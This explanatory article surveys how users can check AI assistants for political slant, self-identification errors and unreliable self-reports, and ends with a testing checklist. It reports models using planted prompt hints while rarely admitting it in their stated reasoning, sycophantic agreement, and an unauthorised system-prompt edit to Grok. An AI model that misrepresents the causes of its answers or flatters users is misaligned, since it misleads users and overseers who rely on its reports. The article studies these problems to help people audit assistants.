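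People with different politics also disagree about which answers lean left. In the largest study of this, Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025) reports that the raters compared anonymised answers in pairs and made 180,126 evaluations in all. Because they didn't see the models' names, their opinion of Elon Musk or OpenAI could not influence the scores directly. An ordinary user knows which assistant is answering, so such opinions can affect their judgment.

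On 18 of the 30 questions, raters saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a milder one in the models of seven. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that the team repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025. Democrats then saw a left-wing slant in three of five major models, and Republicans again saw more of it than Democrats and independents did. Raters' party therefore mostly affected how large the slant seemed to them, but for some models it affected whether they saw one at all.

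One question was whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. Alibaba's model said yes, arguing that abolition promotes fairness and respects human life, but did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Raters scored that answer as left-leaning and one from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-leaning. They scored an answer from Google's Gemini, which gave strong arguments for both sides, as neutral. A user who supports abolition might not notice what Alibaba's answer left out.

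Democrats, Republicans and independents among the raters all gave their highest marks for quality to answers without a slant, though each party's supporters rated answers slanted their way higher than other raters did.

Perceived slant measures readers' reactions, and Hall accepts that an answer can seem neutral and still be wrong. In 2024, Gemini would not say whether Hitler or Musk's memes had harmed society more, an answer that was balanced but absurd. Having an AI rate slant doesn't solve the problem, because the team found that models' ratings often differ from people's. The company rankings are also out of date, since every model has changed. The gap between Republican and Democratic raters is more likely to have lasted, because it is a difference between people. A user can reduce its effect by removing the assistants' names and showing the answers to someone with different politics.

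### Whether the developer intended it

In the late-summer test, Grok scored as the most left-leaning of the major models, although Musk had repeatedly promised the opposite. A model's leaning is therefore poor evidence of what its developer wanted. Training data can produce a leaning by accident. For example, Alpaca's examples made small models more supportive of whatever the topic was.

Better evidence that a developer intended a behaviour would be a written rule that calls for it, together with a change in the behaviour when the rule changes. OpenAI and Anthropic publish enough for a user to look for such a rule. If ChatGPT takes a stance on euthanasia, for example, it is departing from the Model Spec. Zhang and colleagues found that such departures are common on difficult requests. If the behaviour matches the rule, the developer may have intended it, but the match doesn't prove that.

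An instruction in a system prompt is stronger evidence that the company intended a behaviour, but it isn't conclusive. xAI said the edit behind Grok's "white genocide" posts was unauthorised, so someone intended the change, but apparently not the company.

### Whether the assistant will act accordingly

A model's stated values can differ from its choices, as the advice and dilemma experiments found. Its answers to personality questionnaires can also differ from its behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models standard tests of personality and self-control, then observed them in tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent ran in the direction that human psychology would predict, compared with 50 per cent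 expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable made it describe itself as much more agreeable but had no detectable effect on how readily it gave in to a user's opinion.

Broad traits predict particular actions poorly in people too, so the problem may have been that the questions were too broad. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as whether they would turn over cards carefully in a gambling game. It compared each model's statements with its behaviour across about 54 combinations of temperature, system prompt and other settings. When the questions and the task were in the same chat, the correlation was 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for risk-taking. For broad personality traits, the correlation with behaviour on the same tasks never exceeded 0.07.

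Much of that success depended on keeping the task in the same chat. When the task came in a new conversation, the link between stated intentions and behavior collapsed for sycophancy, which suggests that the models had been following their own earlier words. The link survived for implicit bias, but it was negative. In the same-chat test, a stronger stated intention to avoid stereotypes went with more stereotyped choices. Correlations also varied widely between models, from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

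A user can test whether an assistant will resist pressure by applying some in a new chat. Asking the assistant whether it would resist is a much weaker test, and asking in the same chat can change the result. To test political choices, a user can give the assistant a concrete task, such as ranking actual charities or drafting a letter to a member of parliament. Barmettler found that a left-leaning questionnaire score did not carry over to votes on real proposals.

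### When an assistant names itself

Assistants often get their own name wrong. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 models "What model are you?" through their APIs, ten times each. Only 8 per cent of the 250 replies named the exact model. Another 56 per cent were right but incomplete, giving only the company or the model series. About 10 per cent named a different model from the right company, and 25 per cent named the wrong company.

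Asking an assistant several times which model it is does not help, because a model can make the same mistake every time. DeepSeek V4 Flash called itself GPT-4o mini in all ten replies, and Claude Sonnet 5 called itself GPT-5 in all ten. Gemini 3.7 Flash and MiniMax M3 named themselves correctly all ten times, but a user could not tell from the replies alone which models were right. The errors may arise because training text includes many replies in which an assistant introduces itself as an OpenAI product. An assistant in a consumer app may do better because its system prompt can supply the name, but it is then repeating what the developer told it.

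Some models can reliably name the model family they belong to. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested four reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They named the right family in 314 of 320 trials, but never the exact model. A model's accuracy guarantees little about its successor's. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, later claimed to be GPT-5.

### When an assistant explains itself

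If a user asks an assistant why it supports assisted dying, it will usually give reasons. They may be good reasons, but they may not be what caused its answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that when researchers planted hints in prompts, models used the hints but mentioned doing so in only a minority of their written reasoning. Similarly, participants in classic psychology experiments confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably weren't the causes.

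To test whether a model has any access to its own workings, researchers need to know independently what is happening inside it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's models by inserting known concepts into their internal activity. In one example, he calculated a vector for text in capital letters, much as researchers make persona vectors, and added it while the model answered a question about whether it detected an injected thought. Under the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable. He also points out that conversation alone, the only method a user has, can't distinguish real introspection from a plausible invention.

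Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that even in the successful cases, the models may only detect that something is unusual, without recognising that it comes from inside. They added a condition in which the prompt pushed a model towards a concept but its internal activity was left alone. Four publicly available models still frequently reported an injection. The Claude models might have done better, but outsiders can't run the test on them.

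Self-reports are sometimes informative. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Plunkett and others, who trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features. In an invented example, a model might learn to count the price of a flat three times as heavily as its location. The models could then report their weights accurately, and because the weights were random, they could not have inferred them from general knowledge. Plunkett and colleagues note that the models may have stored this knowledge during training rather than observed themselves choosing, but the report is useful either way. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites work in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models could. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes that leading models have some special access to their own tendencies, though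 success on one task did not reliably carry over to another.

These results suggest treating an assistant's description of itself as a prediction that a user can check. This works for specific claims such as "I don't take sides on abortion," which a user can test in ten new chats, but not for vague ones such as "I try to be fair."

### Identifying the model from its answers

A model's trivial preferences identify it far better than its own statements about which model it is. In *CAPTA*, Yan and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions with no right answer. Asked 20 times to pick a colour of the rainbow, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Flash always chose red, while GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 always chose blue. One question only splits the models into groups, but ten carefully selected questions identified the right model among 25 in 99 per cent of trials, whereas the same models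 had named themselves exactly in 8 per cent of replies.

Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, used one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". Tapan Parikh, who also led the election study of GPT and Grok, first recorded how often each of 94 models gave each answer. A new set of answers then goes to the model with the highest score:

score of a model = sum over all answers of log[(times the model gave that answer + 0.1) ÷ (its recorded answers to that question + 0.1 × number of distinct answers)]

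Suppose one model said "petrichor" in six of its eight recorded answers and another never did. Adding 0.1 to each count prevents a single unfamiliar answer from ruling a model out, so a new "petrichor" favours the first model by 6.1 to 0.1, or 61 to 1, before taking the logarithm. With 40 answers, the method identified the exact model 92.5 per cent of the time. Asking 20 questions twice did slightly worse than asking 40 once, so new questions were again more useful than repeats. The style classifier was right 97.1 per cent of the time, but it had only five models to choose from.

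Parikh then checked 96 endpoints, which are particular companies' versions of openly available models, on the marketplace OpenRouter. Ninety-two matched the model they were sold as. One sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick answered like Google's Gemma 4, and Llama 4 Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 candidates. The endpoint also called itself Gemma 4 in two of three replies, while two other providers' versions named Llama every time. The provider billed three test messages at 20, 43 and 24 tokens, the same as providers selling Gemma, while Llama's counts were 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the token counts. The endpoint disappeared from the marketplace within a week of that exchange.

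The self-description was informative here because Parikh could compare it with the same model elsewhere and with two independent measurements. On its own, it would have been as doubtful as DeepSeek's claim to be GPT-4o mini.

Identifying a model this way has limits for an ordinary user. An endpoint sold as Kimi K2.5 looked like the older Kimi K2, but K2.5 gives the same answers with its reasoning turned off, so the mismatch may only be due to that setting. A one-line system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points, and consumer apps add far more text. The method matches a model that isn't among the 94 to its nearest relative. Identifying the model helps a user find which published audits apply to it, but doesn't provide new information about its opinions.

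### A short procedure for checking

A user with an hour or two can still learn something worthwhile. The steps below suit any contested subject.

| Step | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Start each question in a fresh chat, with memory and custom instructions off | The assistant is adapting to earlier messages or saved details |
| Ask about 20 different questions | One unusual issue is passing for a general leaning |
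| Reverse the wording of half of them, so that "yes" favours the other side | The assistant tends to agree with whatever it reads |
| Repeat the surprising answers at least five times | The answer was a fluke, if the repeats nearly all agree |
| Put the same questions to a second assistant in the same mode, and read the answers without names | The leaning is one that most assistants share, or the reader expected it of that brand |
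| Write down the product, model version, mode, search setting and date | A later update looks like inconsistency |

Someone who follows these steps might report that a named product, on a given day and with search off, took the left-leaning side on 16 of 20 questions and still took it when the wording was reversed. Another person could check that claim. It would apply only to that product and those settings, since the API or next month's version might behave differently.

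No step in the table gives access to the training data, the weights, the complete system prompt or the software that routes and filters messages. Turning memory off doesn't hide everything about the user. Żatuchin notes that companies can change how they run a model without changing its version number. Information added to a conversation can also be missing from the bill. When Parikh asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 for the date with no system prompt, all three answered correctly, although OpenRouter's records showed a charge only for the question's 11 tokens.
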